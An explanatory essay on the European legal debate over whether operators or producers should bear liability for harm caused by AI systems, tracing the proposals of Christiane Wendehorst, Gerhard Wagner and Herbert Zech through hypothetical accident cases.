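# Christiane Wendehorst and the Debate over Operator or Producer Liability for AI

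## What is the choice between operator and producer liability?

Liability law governs who bears the cost of an injury. The injured person bears it unless there is a reason to make someone else pay, which in most everyday accidents is that person's carelessness. This rule is harder to apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system can injure someone even when nobody can be shown to have been careless. Since about 2017, European lawyers have debated who should pay in such cases. The two candidates are the operator, who controls the risk of running the system and benefits from running it, and the producer, who makes the product or its software.

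Suppose a cleaning company runs a robot in a public square. The company bought a model built for such places, trained its staff and installed every update. The robot turns suddenly and knocks over a woman walking past, breaking her hip. Engineers examine the robot and find no explanation for the turn. In *AI liability in Europe*, the civil lawyer Christiane Wendehorst (2022) treats a very similar accident as the textbook case in which AI may leave a victim with less compensation than she would otherwise have had.

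If a human cleaner driving a sweeping machine had run into the woman, she would normally have had little trouble proving his negligence, and his employer might also have had to pay under vicarious liability (liability for the conduct of a helper). But a robot cannot owe anyone money, and Wendehorst notes that many courts refuse to treat a machine as a helper whose conduct the company is liable for. The woman therefore needs some other ground for her claim.

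### What the injured woman must prove

Fault liability is liability for harm that someone causes intentionally or by failing to take due care. To win against the company, the woman must show what care it owed her, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused her broken hip. The company would be at fault if it had used the robot for an unsuitable task, failed to monitor it or neglected its updates, but it did none of these things. In a few countries the law presumes fault and leaves the defendant to disprove it. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent specialists appointed by the European Commission, lists Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia in its report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). Even there, the company could produce its maintenance records and would probably avoid liability.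 The woman might instead sue the robot's maker for careless design, but she would have to identify something that a careful engineer would have done differently, and nobody knows what went wrong.

Product liability makes a producer liable for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of fault. A product is defective if it fails to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The woman would have to prove that the robot as a whole was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She would not have to show which part failed, or at what stage of design or manufacture the mistake occurred, as Koch, Borghetti and colleagues explain in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, which Wendehorst co-wrote. A defect can be easy to show in a simple machine, since everyone knows that a lawnmower should not cut off its user's toes. It is less clear how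 much safety people may expect of a learning algorithm in a crowded square. The producer could argue that no machine of this kind avoids every collision, and that this one has fewer than human cleaners do.

Wendehorst doubts that the obstacle is always so serious. A judge might well accept the sudden lunge as evidence of a defect without an analysis of the code. The outcome would depend largely on the country. According to the expert group, most continental courts require near certainty before they accept a fact, while common-law courts require only a probability above one half. In complex cases, courts sometimes relax the standard and accept that a given outcome is the typical effect of a given cause. The gap in protection may therefore be narrower than the textbook case suggests.

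Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm it causes, and the victim need not prove fault or a defect. If a statute imposed strict liability on the cleaning company, the woman would only have to show that the robot ran into her, rather than that she tripped over it while it stood still. The company could not defend itself by showing that it had maintained the robot well. It would escape liability only in rare circumstances such as force majeure. Wendehorst gives the example of a lorry that crashes into the robot and pushes it against a bystander. Legislators often cap the sum payable under such rules. Some writers use the term more loosely, for any liability without fault, and the expert group itself writes of the producer's "strict liability" for defects. The narrow sense is more useful in this debate because a victim who must prove a defect is in a much weaker position than one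 who need not.

Few European countries have a strict liability rule that clearly covers the robot. The expert group found strict liability for computers and software "so far widely unknown" in Europe. France is something of an exception, because its Civil Code holds people liable for anything in their keeping. Italy and Hungary, among others, have general rules for dangerous activities, and a court there would have to decide whether cleaning a square with a robot counts as dangerous.

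### Autonomy and opacity

Lawyers usually trace the difficulty of proof to autonomy and opacity. Autonomy here means unpredicted behaviour and implies nothing about free will. It comes largely from machine learning, in which developers let a system adjust itself to data instead of programming a reaction to every situation. As a result, the Berlin law professor Herbert Zech (2021) writes in *Liability for AI*, programmers no longer need to know in advance every state the system may enter, and they have less influence over its behaviour. For example, a robot that learned from recordings of dry squares may encounter low sunlight on wet paving for the first time on the morning of the accident.

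This undermines a claim based on fault, because a duty of care covers only what a careful person could have known. As Zech puts it, there is "no duty to avoid the unknowable". A claim based on defect is also difficult. The expert group left open whether an unpredictable deviation counts as a defect, and added that even if it does, the producer might argue that the science of the day could not have revealed the problem.

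Opacity means that people cannot trace the behaviour to a cause. The expert group compares two smoke detectors that fail to sound. Anyone who opens the first can see that its wiring is faulty, but finding the error in the second one's firmware (the software built into the device) takes careful analysis of the code. Machine learning makes the search harder, because the behaviour results from training on data and there may be no line of code that corresponds to the sudden turn. Experts may be able to reconstruct some of what happened, but the woman has to decide whether to risk the expense before she knows her chances of winning.

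Even when opacity is not a problem, a robot's autonomy can defeat a negligence claim. Suppose it was clear from the robot's full log that its vision software had misclassified a shadow as an obstacle. The cause would be known, but if no careful engineer would have foreseen the error, the claim would still fail. Strict liability spares the woman both problems because she does not have to explain why the robot turned. It helps less when causation itself is in doubt, which is Zech's worry about connected machines. If faulty data from a vehicle or an online platform sent the robot off course, she would know which machine hit her but might never find out who supplied the data.

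### Car keepers and manufacturers

European law already contains a model for each answer. Many states hold the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually its owner, strictly liable for accidents. Section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act does this, and the German legislature deliberately left it unchanged when it adapted the Act to automated vehicles. Wendehorst says the vast majority of EU jurisdictions have such rules, while the expert group says, more cautiously, that "many, but not all" do. Malta bases liability on fault, as Poland does for collisions and Spain for property damage. Compulsory insurance backs these rules, and EU law gives the victim a direct claim against the insurer. In most of Europe, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car is therefore no worse off than one hit by a human driver. According to Wendehorst, the remaining dispute over cars is whether the owner or the manufacturer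 should carry the insurance burden.

Strict liability of this kind spread from the nineteenth century onwards, as legislators permitted railways, and later power lines and nuclear plants, but attached liability to the remaining risk. The usual justification is that the person held liable both benefits from the source of the risk and controls it. A car's owner, for example, benefits from using the car and decides when, where and how to drive and repair it. Zech gives less weight to control in this case because he thinks the strict liability of car owners mainly spreads the cost of accidents and does little to reduce the risk.

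The model for producer liability is the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes a producer liable for death, personal injury and damage to consumer property caused by a defect in its product. An importer into the EU counts as a producer, and where several parties are liable, the victim can claim from any of them. A producer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation or, in most member states, that scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Claims under the directive lapse ten years after the product's release.

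The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive was designed for physical objects that are finished when they leave the factory. It is unclear whether software fits its definition of a product, and because the directive judges defects at the time of release, it does not cover a flaw introduced by a later update. In 2024 the EU adopted a successor that expressly includes software. Gerhard Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, calls it a complete overhaul.

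Each model combines a rule about who pays with a rule about when they must pay. The car's keeper pays whether or not there was a defect, while the producer pays only if there was one. A legislature could combine these rules differently, by making operators liable only for fault or making producers strictly liable for whatever their robots do. For a producer, strict liability is very different from the 1985 rule, at least if Zech is right that product liability is negligence liability in practice, because a finding of defect implies that the producer was negligent. "The producer should pay" could therefore refer to either rule, and under the 1985 rule the woman in the square may still receive no compensation.

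### Recourse

The party that compensates the victim may recover some or all of the money from another party through a claim called recourse. In an example from the expert group, the operator of an autonomous vehicle compensates an injured person under strict liability, then seeks recourse from the vehicle's producer because a product defect caused the accident. With ordinary cars, the keeper's insurer often brings the recourse claim. The victim may also sue the manufacturer directly, as Koch and colleagues point out, but she then has to prove the defect herself.

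The choice between operator and producer matters because recourse can correct a wrong first answer only when the second claim succeeds. If the cleaning company pays the woman and then claims against the producer for a defect, it has to prove the defect that she could not prove, and the expert group warns that opacity causes similar difficulties at this stage. The company is better placed than she is because it has the robot, probably some of its records, and an insurer with experience of such disputes. That may still not be enough if nobody can explain the accident, and then the loss stays with whoever paid first. The 1985 directive also leaves recourse to national law, so a company's prospects vary by country, which is why Koch and colleagues want a common system.

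### The scholars and their disagreement

Wendehorst is professor of civil law at the University of Vienna and was president from 2017 to 2021 of the European Law Institute, an association of jurists that works to improve European law. She was a member of the expert group and its drafting committee, according to the institute's *ELI President Contributes to the Output of the European Commission’s Expert Group* (2019). She introduced the distinction between frontend operators, who mainly decide on a system's use, and backend operators, who continuously define its features. The term "operator liability" only partly describes her position, since a backend operator may also be the producer and her recommendations differ by type of machine.

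Wagner has held the chair of private law, business law and economic analysis of law at Humboldt University in Berlin since 2013, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*. He wrote about liability and insurance as ways to steer technology as early as 1999. Zech holds the chair of civil law, technology and IT law at the same university. He studied biology as well as law, according to the European Law Institute's *Herbert Zech*. In 2020 he wrote an expert opinion for the German Jurists' Conference on whether autonomous systems need new liability rules. Neither man appears among the sixteen members of the New Technologies Formation, the part of the expert group that wrote the 2019 report.

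The two sides start from much the same principle. The expert group would place strict liability on the person who controls the risk of a technology and benefits from its operation, and Zech holds that liability should follow risk control. The principle is harder to apply to the robot. The cleaning company chose to run it in that square at that hour, with those people around. The producer determined how it would move there, and may have changed that with an update the night before. The choice depends on which of them controls the risk, and on whether product liability law or a separate law on operators should make that party pay.

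## What did Christiane Wendehorst propose, and who would have paid?

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies discussed at length whether strict liability should fall on the owner of a machine or on its producer. The best argument for holding the producer liable concerned self-driving cars. Human error used to cause most road accidents, but malfunctions will cause most of them in future, and the producer can prevent a malfunction more cheaply than the owner can. But the owner still chooses each trip and benefits from it. Owners would also still pay for insurance if the producer were liable, because its cost would be included in the price of the car.

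The group recommended strict liability for the operator. Depending on the machine, the operator could be the owner, the producer or another company that keeps the system running.

### The test of greater control

The group's rules for operators are in key findings 9 to 12 of its report. Finding 9 recommends strict liability for cases such as machines that run in non-private places and may typically cause significant harm. The experts were thinking of vehicles, drones and robots above a certain weight and speed, and they left out smart home appliances. They also doubted that strict liability should cover stationary machines such as surgical or industrial robots, because few people come near them and contracts or workers' compensation protect those who do. But they thought that if a factory's transport robot strays into the street and runs into a passer-by, the factory should pay even if none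 of its staff made a mistake.

Under finding 10, the operator is liable. Finding 11 covers machines with both a frontend operator, who decides on their use, and a backend operator, who defines their features and provides essential support. Whichever has more control over the risk should be strictly liable. The group did not want to compare the operators' benefits because these are hard to measure. A backend operator may earn money from the machine's data, from usage fees, or from a single payment at sale. According to finding 12, legislators may also have to revise existing defences. Some national traffic laws, for example, excuse the liable person if the accident was unavoidable, which fits badly where no human controls the car.

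The expert group illustrates the two roles with a privately owned self-driving car. The owner is the frontend operator because she decides whether to take the car shopping or on a business trip, and how often. The producer or another service provider is the backend operator. It supplies navigation from the cloud, updates the maps and driving software, and decides when the car needs maintenance.

If this car hits a cyclist, who is liable depends on how automated the car is. The group expected the frontend operator to have more control "very often", which would leave the owner liable, much as she is in most of Europe today. As automation increases, control moves to the backend, and a company could then be liable even though it had sold the car. For levels 4 and 5, the highest levels of automation, the group suggested that the legislature could name the provider that runs the system and registers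 the car as the operator. That provider would buy the insurance and pass the premiums on in its fees.

In a variant of the example, one company runs a fleet of such cars as a ride service and also operates the backend. It decides both where the cars go and how they drive, so there is no other operator's control to compare with its own, and the company pays.

The case of the cleaning robot in the square is harder, because the group offers no way to compare the cleaning company's control over where the robot ran with the producer's control over how it moved. Each firm could argue that the other had more control, and the injured woman might sue the wrong one. The experts thought that legislators should ideally decide in advance which operator is liable for which machines, so finding 11 is probably better advice for a legislature than for a court.

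### The operator in Parliament's draft

The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) soon took up Wendehorst's terms for the two operators, using them in its report of 5 October 2020, according to the University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of 'frontend operator'* (2020). The full Parliament adopted its draft regulation on 20 October.

Article 3 of the draft defined a backend operator much as the group had, but required only "a degree of control" over the risk. Parliament thus dropped the comparison of how much control each operator had. Both operators could be liable for the same accident, unless the 1985 Product Liability Directive already covered the backend operator.

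In May 2020, Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the draft, issued *Factsheet AI liability*, which already divided liability into two tiers: strict liability for operators of "high-risk" systems and fault liability for everyone else. Article 4 of the draft set out the strict liability rule and made insurance compulsory. An annex was to list every high-risk system, and the Commission was to review the list at least every six months. But as Wendehorst later pointed out, Parliament did not indicate which systems belonged on it, so nobody could tell whether the cleaning robot would be included.

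If it was not, Article 8 applied. A court would have presumed that the company was at fault unless it proved that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. The cleaning company had done all of this, so the woman would have received nothing from it under this second tier.

Wendehorst nevertheless thought Article 8 too strict, because it would have covered consumers as well as businesses. The owner of a smart lawnmower or kitchen stove would have had to prove diligence on every point, apparently even where a missing update could not have caused the accident. Many consumers lack the skills to keep such devices up to date, and few national laws expose them to a comparable risk. She suspected that some supporters of the article wanted to pre-empt stricter national rules and that others wrongly believed it would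 help consumers.

Besides injury and property damage, Parliament's draft covered "significant immaterial harm" that led to a verifiable economic loss. Wendehorst objected to this too. If recruitment software counted as high-risk and its advice led an employer to reject a candidate, the operator would owe the candidate full compensation for lost income, even if the advice was sound and nobody had discriminated, because strict liability requires only causation. The law recognises no general duty to avoid causing such losses, and insurers would find them difficult to cover. She hoped that neither provision would become EU law, and the Commission never proposed the regulation.

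### Old and new machines

Wendehorst worked out her own allocation of liability in late 2020, shortly after Parliament's vote. She starts with the kind of harm, and argues that strict liability should cover physical risks, in which she includes damage to data and other digital systems, and psychological harm that amounts to a recognised illness. The accident must also be typical of the device or of connected devices generally. Strict liability is appropriate if a smart watering system floods a building, but not if someone cuts a finger on a sharp edge of its handle, since any object with a handle could do the same.

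Wendehorst then limits strict liability to devices that pose a serious danger, because under it even a party that takes the best possible precautions may have to pay quite often. Such a party seldom has to pay under product liability and never under fault liability. Her limit leaves roughly the machines that the expert group had in mind. Her examples are vehicles, larger drones, delivery robots, large cleaning robots and big lawnmowers in public spaces.

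She finds equally strong arguments for making either the producer or the operator pay. The producer has the most control over the development of the AI and over later updates, and safety law already requires it to keep the product safe. But national rules on strict liability fall almost entirely on owners and other long-term users, so a special rule for producers of AI devices would make the system inconsistent. Owners also control how much a device is used, and a person who commutes every day in a self-driving car endangers others far more than one who takes the same model shopping once a week. Making the backend operator liable has a practical advantage, because most member states could add this liability to their existing schemes.

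Since control does not determine whether the operator or the producer should be liable, Wendehorst turns to legal certainty, coherence and practicality. On these grounds, she reaches different answers for familiar and unfamiliar machines.

Most countries already make someone strictly liable for cars and larger drones. Wendehorst would keep a single regime for each type of machine, with or without AI, because it makes no difference to a pedestrian whether software or another component failed. The legislature could still move liability, or the duty to insure, from the owner to the backend operator above a set level of automation. If it is unclear who the backend operator is, she would treat the producer as the backend operator. This lends some support to Wagner's later reading of the backend operator as a producer in disguise.

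For new kinds of device, there is no existing regime to disrupt. Wendehorst saw the reason for strict liability in these cases as the risk from the AI itself, which the producer or backend operator mostly controls. She also argued that a manufacturer can follow Parliament's six-monthly list and adjust its insurance, but a household cannot reasonably do so. She concluded that consumers should never be strictly liable for these devices. She left open the possibility of strict liability for businesses that use them, writing at one point of strict liability for backend operators or, "at most", professional frontend operators.

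The cleaning robot in the accident that European lawyers discuss most seems to belong in this group, because few countries impose strict liability on ordinary sweeping machines. If so, although Wendehorst is associated with operator liability, her proposal would probably have made the robot's producer, or the backend operator that updated it, pay the woman. The cleaning company would have been liable only in exceptional cases.

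Wendehorst then asks whether this scheme is worth the effort, since a small change to the Product Liability Directive might do as well or better. The victim would have to show only that the AI might have caused harm of this type, for instance because the robot moved towards her, and would not have to prove a defect. For the woman in the square, this would come very close to making the producer strictly liable. A separate regime would then be mainly symbolic, but Wendehorst thinks it might still be wise because it could increase public trust and prevent member states from adopting conflicting rules.

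### The bank clerk and the scoring software

None of this helps someone who suffers only financial harm from an AI system. Wendehorst gives that problem much more weight in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter she wrote mostly in 2021 and published in 2022. She proposes that AI liability should rest on four pillars: reformed product liability, strict operator liability for devices that pose a high physical risk, vicarious liability of operators, and liability for an operator's own fault or breach of regulatory duties.

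Wendehorst explains vicarious liability with the example of a bank. If a clerk miscalculates a customer's credit score, the clerk, the bank or both will usually be liable, but if software makes the same mistake, quite possibly nobody is. The bank can avoid liability by showing that it bought the system from a recognised provider and monitored it properly. The customer cannot use product liability against the producer either, because it does not cover purely financial losses. In a later version of the example, the customer is refused credit during a cash shortage and has to sell a business below its market price.

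Wendehorst proposes treating the software's mistake like the clerk's. The expert group had recommended the same in findings 18 and 19, which extend an employer's liability for human helpers to machines that do equivalent work. In the modest version, each country would apply its own rules on helpers to AI. Those rules differ greatly, so the customer's chance of compensation would depend on the country. In the more ambitious version, a uniform European rule would make a business or public authority liable whenever its staff or its AI failed, for whatever reason, to perform as well as one could reasonably expect.

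This requires a standard for judging a machine. The expert group reached no final conclusion, but it leaned towards using the human standard until machines are better than people at preventing harm, and then comparing them with similar technology on the market. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, its performance is inadequate and the hospital should pay. The case is harder if the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would make. It then depends on whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, as it might with an X-ray machine.

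Vicarious liability is thus close to strict liability, except that the operator is liable only if the machine performed badly. It therefore avoids Wendehorst's objection to Parliament's rule on immaterial harm. A rejected applicant, for example, would have a claim only if the software had assessed the application improperly. The operator must also have owed a duty, such as a duty to assess applicants without discrimination.

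In the square, the rule would make the cleaning company liable, and the company could no longer defend itself with its maintenance records, at least in countries where an employer cannot avoid liability for its staff in that way either. Wendehorst's proposals would therefore have let the woman sue more than one party, and the company could not have avoided liability simply by replacing its staff with robots.

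In 2020 Wendehorst had offered the relaxed proof of defect as a possible substitute for a strict liability regime, but the chapter puts it in the product liability pillar and keeps strict liability as a separate pillar. In outlining the strict liability pillar, she does not choose between frontend and backend operators and focuses mainly on limiting which machines are covered. Millions of businesses use small robot vacuum cleaners at night, and making all of them insure against strict liability would, in her view, benefit only the insurance industry. Strict liability might cover large cleaning machines in public spaces, but it should then apply whether a computer or a human steers them.

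In 2022 Wendehorst co-wrote a response to the Commission with Koch and other scholars. They likewise endorsed vicarious liability and would consider strict liability only for inherently dangerous AI. They were more open to presumed fault than she had been when she criticised Article 8. They wrote that a rebuttable presumption of a breach of duty of care "might strike the right balance", provided that legislators used it cautiously. Seven scholars signed the response, so it is weak evidence that Wendehorst herself had changed her mind.

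### From strict liability to product liability

In September 2022, when the Commission was about to publish its own proposals, Wendehorst reviewed the options it had put to public consultation. She again doubted that a new strict liability regime would be worthwhile, because most AI systems likely to injure people, such as cars and aircraft, already fall under strict liability in most member states. She could name only a few exceptions, including lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones, and she suggested it might be simpler to extend the existing laws on vehicles or aircraft to them.

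The alternatives were to make defects or fault easier to prove. For defects, the law could tell courts to infer one whenever an AI product clearly malfunctioned, and could require defendants to disclose technical data. If a defendant refused, the court would assume that the missing data supported the victim. She thought shifting the burden of proving fault would be less useful. It would be harsh on consumers, as Article 8 would have been. Businesses would keep better records and comply more carefully with the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, but a careful operator could still "hide behind the AI". This option would therefore help neither the bank's customer nor the woman in the square.

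Wendehorst most regretted that the Commission's consultation left out a general rule attributing an AI system's malfunctions to whoever deploys it. Such a rule would have been "fairly straightforward", but she gave it little chance. This is the clearest shift in her position. In 2020 she had discussed vicarious liability briefly and focused on strict liability. Two years later she thought strict liability was probably unnecessary, and the reform she most wanted was vicarious liability for machines that replace employees. She remained concerned about consumers and doubtful about a special strict liability regime for AI.

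Wendehorst addressed the choice between operator and producer liability in *Product Liability or Operator Liability for AI* (2023), then turned to producer liability in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Produkthaftung* (2024). In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a written statement to the German parliament, she reports that she had already drafted a new product liability directive in 2021 and 2022 and shared it with the Commission. The European Law Institute built its own published draft on hers.

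The statement concerns the German bill to implement the 2024 Product Liability Directive. Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026) lists Wendehorst and Wagner among the seven experts at the hearing on 13 April. Wendehorst argued that Germany could go further than the directive where EU law leaves room, for example by spelling out when companies are liable for breaching product safety duties. She said companies would be better off with a clear statute, because courts will otherwise develop this liability themselves, perhaps by shifting the burden of proof. This was her reply to the view, held by many politicians, that such additions are bad for business. She did not ask the Bundestag for strict operator liability.

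## Why did Gerhard Wagner and Herbert Zech put the producer first?

Gerhard Wagner argued in a chapter dated July 2021 that Parliament's draft of October 2020 was misguided in focusing on the liability of AI users, because manufacturers determine how safe a system is. He wanted to reform the Product Liability Directive rather than create a separate law on operators. Herbert Zech also put producers first, but he considered product liability too weak for the most dangerous systems.

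### Control and the lawnmower

Wagner's argument starts from a change in who controls a machine. The driver of an ordinary car decides how fast to drive and when to brake. In a self-driving car the software controls both, and the passenger chooses little more than the destination and departure time. Zech describes the same shift from user to manufacturer, but adds that when a system learns, part of the control passes from the programmer to whoever trains it, who may be the operator. A cleaning company that trained its robot on its own recordings of the square would have some influence over how the robot moved there. Wagner's premise is therefore strongest for machines that arrive fully trained and that only the producer can alter.

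Wagner's next premise is that liability should fall on whoever controls the risk, because the threat of damages reduces accidents only if the person threatened can reduce the risk. Making a car's owner pay when the software brakes too late will not improve the software, but a producer that has to pay has a reason to improve it, and one improvement reaches every car of that model. Wagner concludes that legislators should tighten producers' liability in the directive that already governs it.

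This does not yet show that operators should be spared, since a legislature could tighten the liability of both. Wagner addresses this with the example of a lawnmower. In most countries, a man who injures his neighbour with an ordinary lawnmower pays only if he was careless. If he buys a robotic mower, he has less control over the blades than when he pushed the mower himself. It would be odd to respond to that loss of control by making him liable more often. On this view, AI justifies stricter liability for the producer but not for the owner.

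The example is convincing about the owner, but it leaves out the neighbour. She could usually have shown that the owner pushed the old mower carelessly. She may have no such claim against the owner of a robot, so Wagner's solution protects her only if product liability becomes strong enough to replace that claim. The robot may also run unattended every day, whereas its owner used to mow once a week.

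Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, argue for operator liability in general on similar grounds. They say that many risks depend on how and how much people use AI, and that a victim can hardly trace these risks to a defect. They also reject the excuse that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do, because the operator added to the risk by keeping the system running and benefited from doing so. This argument is weak against the owner of a small mower in a private garden, whom Wendehorst would also have spared, but much stronger against a company with a thousand delivery robots on the pavement.

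### The backend operator as producer

Wagner considers Parliament's backend operator largely a producer under another name. The company that wrote a car's driving software normally also updates it, and few others could. A special liability for backend operators would therefore mostly apply to companies that product liability already covers, and Wagner thinks this would create needless friction between the two laws.

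Parliament tried to settle the overlap in Article 11. The new regulation took precedence over the 1985 directive if the producer was also the system's only operator or its frontend operator. If the producer was the backend operator, the directive applied to it instead.

Wagner tests these rules on a carmaker that runs its own fleet of self-driving cars. If such cars are on the list of high-risk systems, the carmaker is strictly liable when one hits a pedestrian, because it is the only operator. If it transfers the fleet to a subsidiary, the subsidiary becomes the frontend operator and the carmaker remains only the backend operator. The directive then governs the carmaker's liability, so the pedestrian has to prove a defect to get money from it, even though the same engineers still write the same software for the same cars.

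The pedestrian would still be compensated, because the subsidiary would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Zech (2020), in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, discusses the related danger that firms will run risky technology through companies with too little capital to pay damages, and he too relies on compulsory insurance or other financial security. But the carmaker would have less incentive to improve the software, because the subsidiary's insurer could recover its money from the carmaker only by proving a defect. As the parent company, the carmaker would at least notice if its subsidiary's premiums rose. It would not have even that reason to improve the software if it had sold the cars to an independent taxi firm.

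The case shows a flaw in Article 11, but Parliament could have fixed it by giving the regulation precedence for every producer that is also an operator. Also, some backend operators are not producers. If a robot's maker goes bankrupt and another firm takes over the updates and the cloud service, that firm has control but did not make the robot. Wagner's approach works for such firms only if product liability law defines the producer broadly enough to include them.

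In *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, Zech observes that the draft designates operators as the responsible parties and does not conclusively clarify the responsibility of manufacturers. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a later study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, advocates strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. That would end the distinction between frontend and backend operators, but the operator's liability would still overlap with product liability when the operator is also the producer.

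### Zech's case for strict liability

Zech regards product liability under the 1985 directive as negligence liability in practice, so he thinks it has the same weaknesses. Courts decide how much care is enough by weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers, but judges know less about a new technology than the people developing it. They also judge after the accident, when the danger looks more obvious. Fault liability is supposed to encourage potential victims to protect themselves, since they bear the losses from accidents that are nobody's fault. But people cannot guard against a kind of machine they know nothing about, or avoid machines that are everywhere.

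Zech argues that fault liability promoted new technology in the early industrial period at the expense of the people that technology injured. He finds that unacceptable today and thinks it could turn the public against the technology. He also objects to courts helping victims by demanding so much care that fault liability becomes almost strict. In his view, they would be doing the legislature's work, and companies could not predict what the courts would require next.

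Under strict liability, a company has to compare all the harm it expects to cause with the benefit it expects to gain. It can use knowledge that no court or regulator has, and if the expected harm is greater, it will hold the system back or make it safer. Schäfer and Ott, in a standard German textbook on the economics of private law, doubt that this works for unknown risks, since nobody can weigh them. Zech replies that ignorance is a matter of degree. The maker of a new learning robot may not know how it will fail, but it does know that it cannot fully foresee the failures. Zech's reply seems right but limited, since a company in that position can decide to test for longer but still cannot tell which precaution to take.

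Zech also answers the common objection that strict liability discourages innovation. He argues that strict liability forbids nothing, whereas a government that cannot assess a risk may see no alternative to a ban. To keep the cost calculable, he would cap damages and apply strict liability only to certain clearly defined systems with high risks.

Zech uses the same reasoning to decide who should be liable. Producers have the relevant knowledge, and so do some operators, such as a company whose main business is running automated vehicles or one that trains its own systems. Zech would add strict liability for operators with such expertise but not for consumers, because he holds that the argument from private knowledge does not apply to people who have none. His position on new kinds of device is therefore close to Wendehorst's.

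If a statute listed large cleaning robots, Zech's rule would make the robot's producer compensate the woman in the square even if she could not prove a defect. The cleaning company would be strictly liable only if its experience with robots gave it special knowledge of the risk, which is doubtful for a firm that bought a finished model and followed the instructions.

### Insurance for connected machines

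Strict liability still requires the victim to show whose system caused the harm, which may be impossible if a robot acts on data from other machines and platforms. In such cases, Zech worries about incentives as much as compensation. If the robot's operator always pays because no one else can be found, the supplier of faulty data has no reason to be careful.

For such a world, he suggests replacing liability with an accident insurance scheme modelled on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. A victim would have to show only that a system of a type covered by the scheme had caused the injury. Producers and professional operators would finance the scheme through contributions that rise with the risk class of their systems, plus surcharges for misconduct. The insurer could also demand repayment from a company that had broken its duties. It would then face the same problem of proof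 that victims face under liability, as Zech concedes, but it would be more evenly matched with technology companies than an injured individual is. It would also learn from the accidents it paid for and could publish its findings.

Zech treats insurance as a long-term topic. In the medium term he would consider strict liability for defined systems, and in the short term he expects courts to adjust duties of care and the burden of proof. The German Jurists' Conference, for which he wrote his 2020 opinion, debated the subject in Bonn in September 2022. Its most far-reaching recommendations concerned matters that courts could handle immediately. According to Koster (2022), the participants recommended that German courts presume a digital autonomous system to be defective once it has caused harm. They also recommended that, once the defect is established, courts presume that it caused the victim's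 injury. The producer could rebut both presumptions.

Wagner, who chaired the session, called the resolutions astonishingly progressive by the conference's standards. In the case of the woman in the square, they would come close to strict liability, because the producer could hardly prove that the robot was sound if its engineers could not explain why it turned. The participants also asked the EU to state in the directive that it covers software, and to make producers of digital products liable for development risks, which are dangers that nobody could have discovered when the product came out.

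Strict liability itself had less political support. The Justizministerkonferenz, the conference of Germany's federal and state justice ministers, later welcomed the European Commission's decision not to propose it for AI producers or operators.

### Care and amount of use

An example with invented figures illustrates how far the premise about control applies. Suppose the producer of a self-driving car can spend €200,000 to fix a software flaw and prevent €500,000 of expected harm. After the fix, one owner considers an extra trip that is worth €0.50 to her but causes €1 of expected harm to other people. The fix would make society as a whole €300,000 better off, while the trip would make it €0.50 worse off.

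If the producer is strictly liable, it makes the fix, because paying for the harm would cost more. But the owner still takes the trip, because she gains 50 cents and the producer bears the expected harm. The producer will add its expected liability to the price of the car, which may put off some buyers, but once the owner has bought the car, another trip adds nothing to the price. The commuter and the Saturday shopper have paid the same amount for very different risks, which is Wendehorst's objection from usage. A company that rents out rides can avoid this problem by including the €1 in the fare, and the passenger will then stay at home.

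If the owner is strictly liable and uninsured, she compares €0.50 with €1 and does not take the trip. But the law usually requires her to insure. If her premium is a flat sum per year, the extra trip again costs her nothing, so operator liability discourages it no more than producer liability did. An insured owner has a reason to skip the trip only if her insurer charges by distance or by trip. This supports Zech's view that the strict liability of car owners mainly spreads costs. Fault liability would not change her decision either, because taking an unnecessary trip is not careless.

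Owner liability gives the producer no direct reason to spend €200,000 on the fix, but the market may. If there are 10,000 cars, the fix costs €20 per car and saves each owner €50 in expected liability, so informed buyers would pay for it. Few buyers can judge driving software, but insurers can see which models cause the most claims and charge more to insure them.

Recourse can have the same effect. Leaving legal costs aside, the producer will fix the flaw if it expects insurers to recover more than 40 per cent of the €500,000 from it. If opaque software keeps the expected recovery below that share, ignoring the flaw is cheaper. Wagner's reform of product liability would be useful even in a country that kept owners strictly liable, because recourse is more likely to succeed when defects are easier to prove.

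A court could also divide the damages. With these figures, the producer must bear more than 40 per cent and the owner more than half, so a division of 45 to 55 would correct both decisions. If the trip were worth 70 cents to the owner, no division would correct both, because she would have to bear more than 70 per cent and the producer more than 40, which adds up to more than 100 per cent.

Wagner's premise about control is therefore sound for how a machine behaves, but it does not settle how much people should use the machine. The amount of use matters more for some machines than for others. Car owners differ greatly in how far they travel, which is a serious reason to keep some of the cost on them, provided that premiums reflect use.

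### Consistency with national law

Wendehorst's other reply was that national strict liability already falls on owners and other long-term users. In Germany this is clearest for cars. The Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, a traffic law conference, stated in its recommendation *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/Haftung beim autonomen Fahren* (2023) that the keeper's strict liability is technology-neutral and covers AI-controlled vehicles. Lohsse and colleagues likewise argue that the same rules should apply to cars with and without a driver, and that operators should be strictly liable, alongside the producer's liability for defects.

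Wagner appeals to consistency too, but uses it to argue against Parliament. A special EU rule of strict liability for high-risk AI would conflict with national rules that treat all cars alike. Parliament's fault rule for the users of other AI systems would also force some countries to abandon rules more generous to victims. France, which holds people liable for harm caused by anything in their keeping, would presumably be one of them.

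These objections to a separate European law on AI operators do not apply to national rules on car keepers, which can remain in place while the EU tightens producers' liability.

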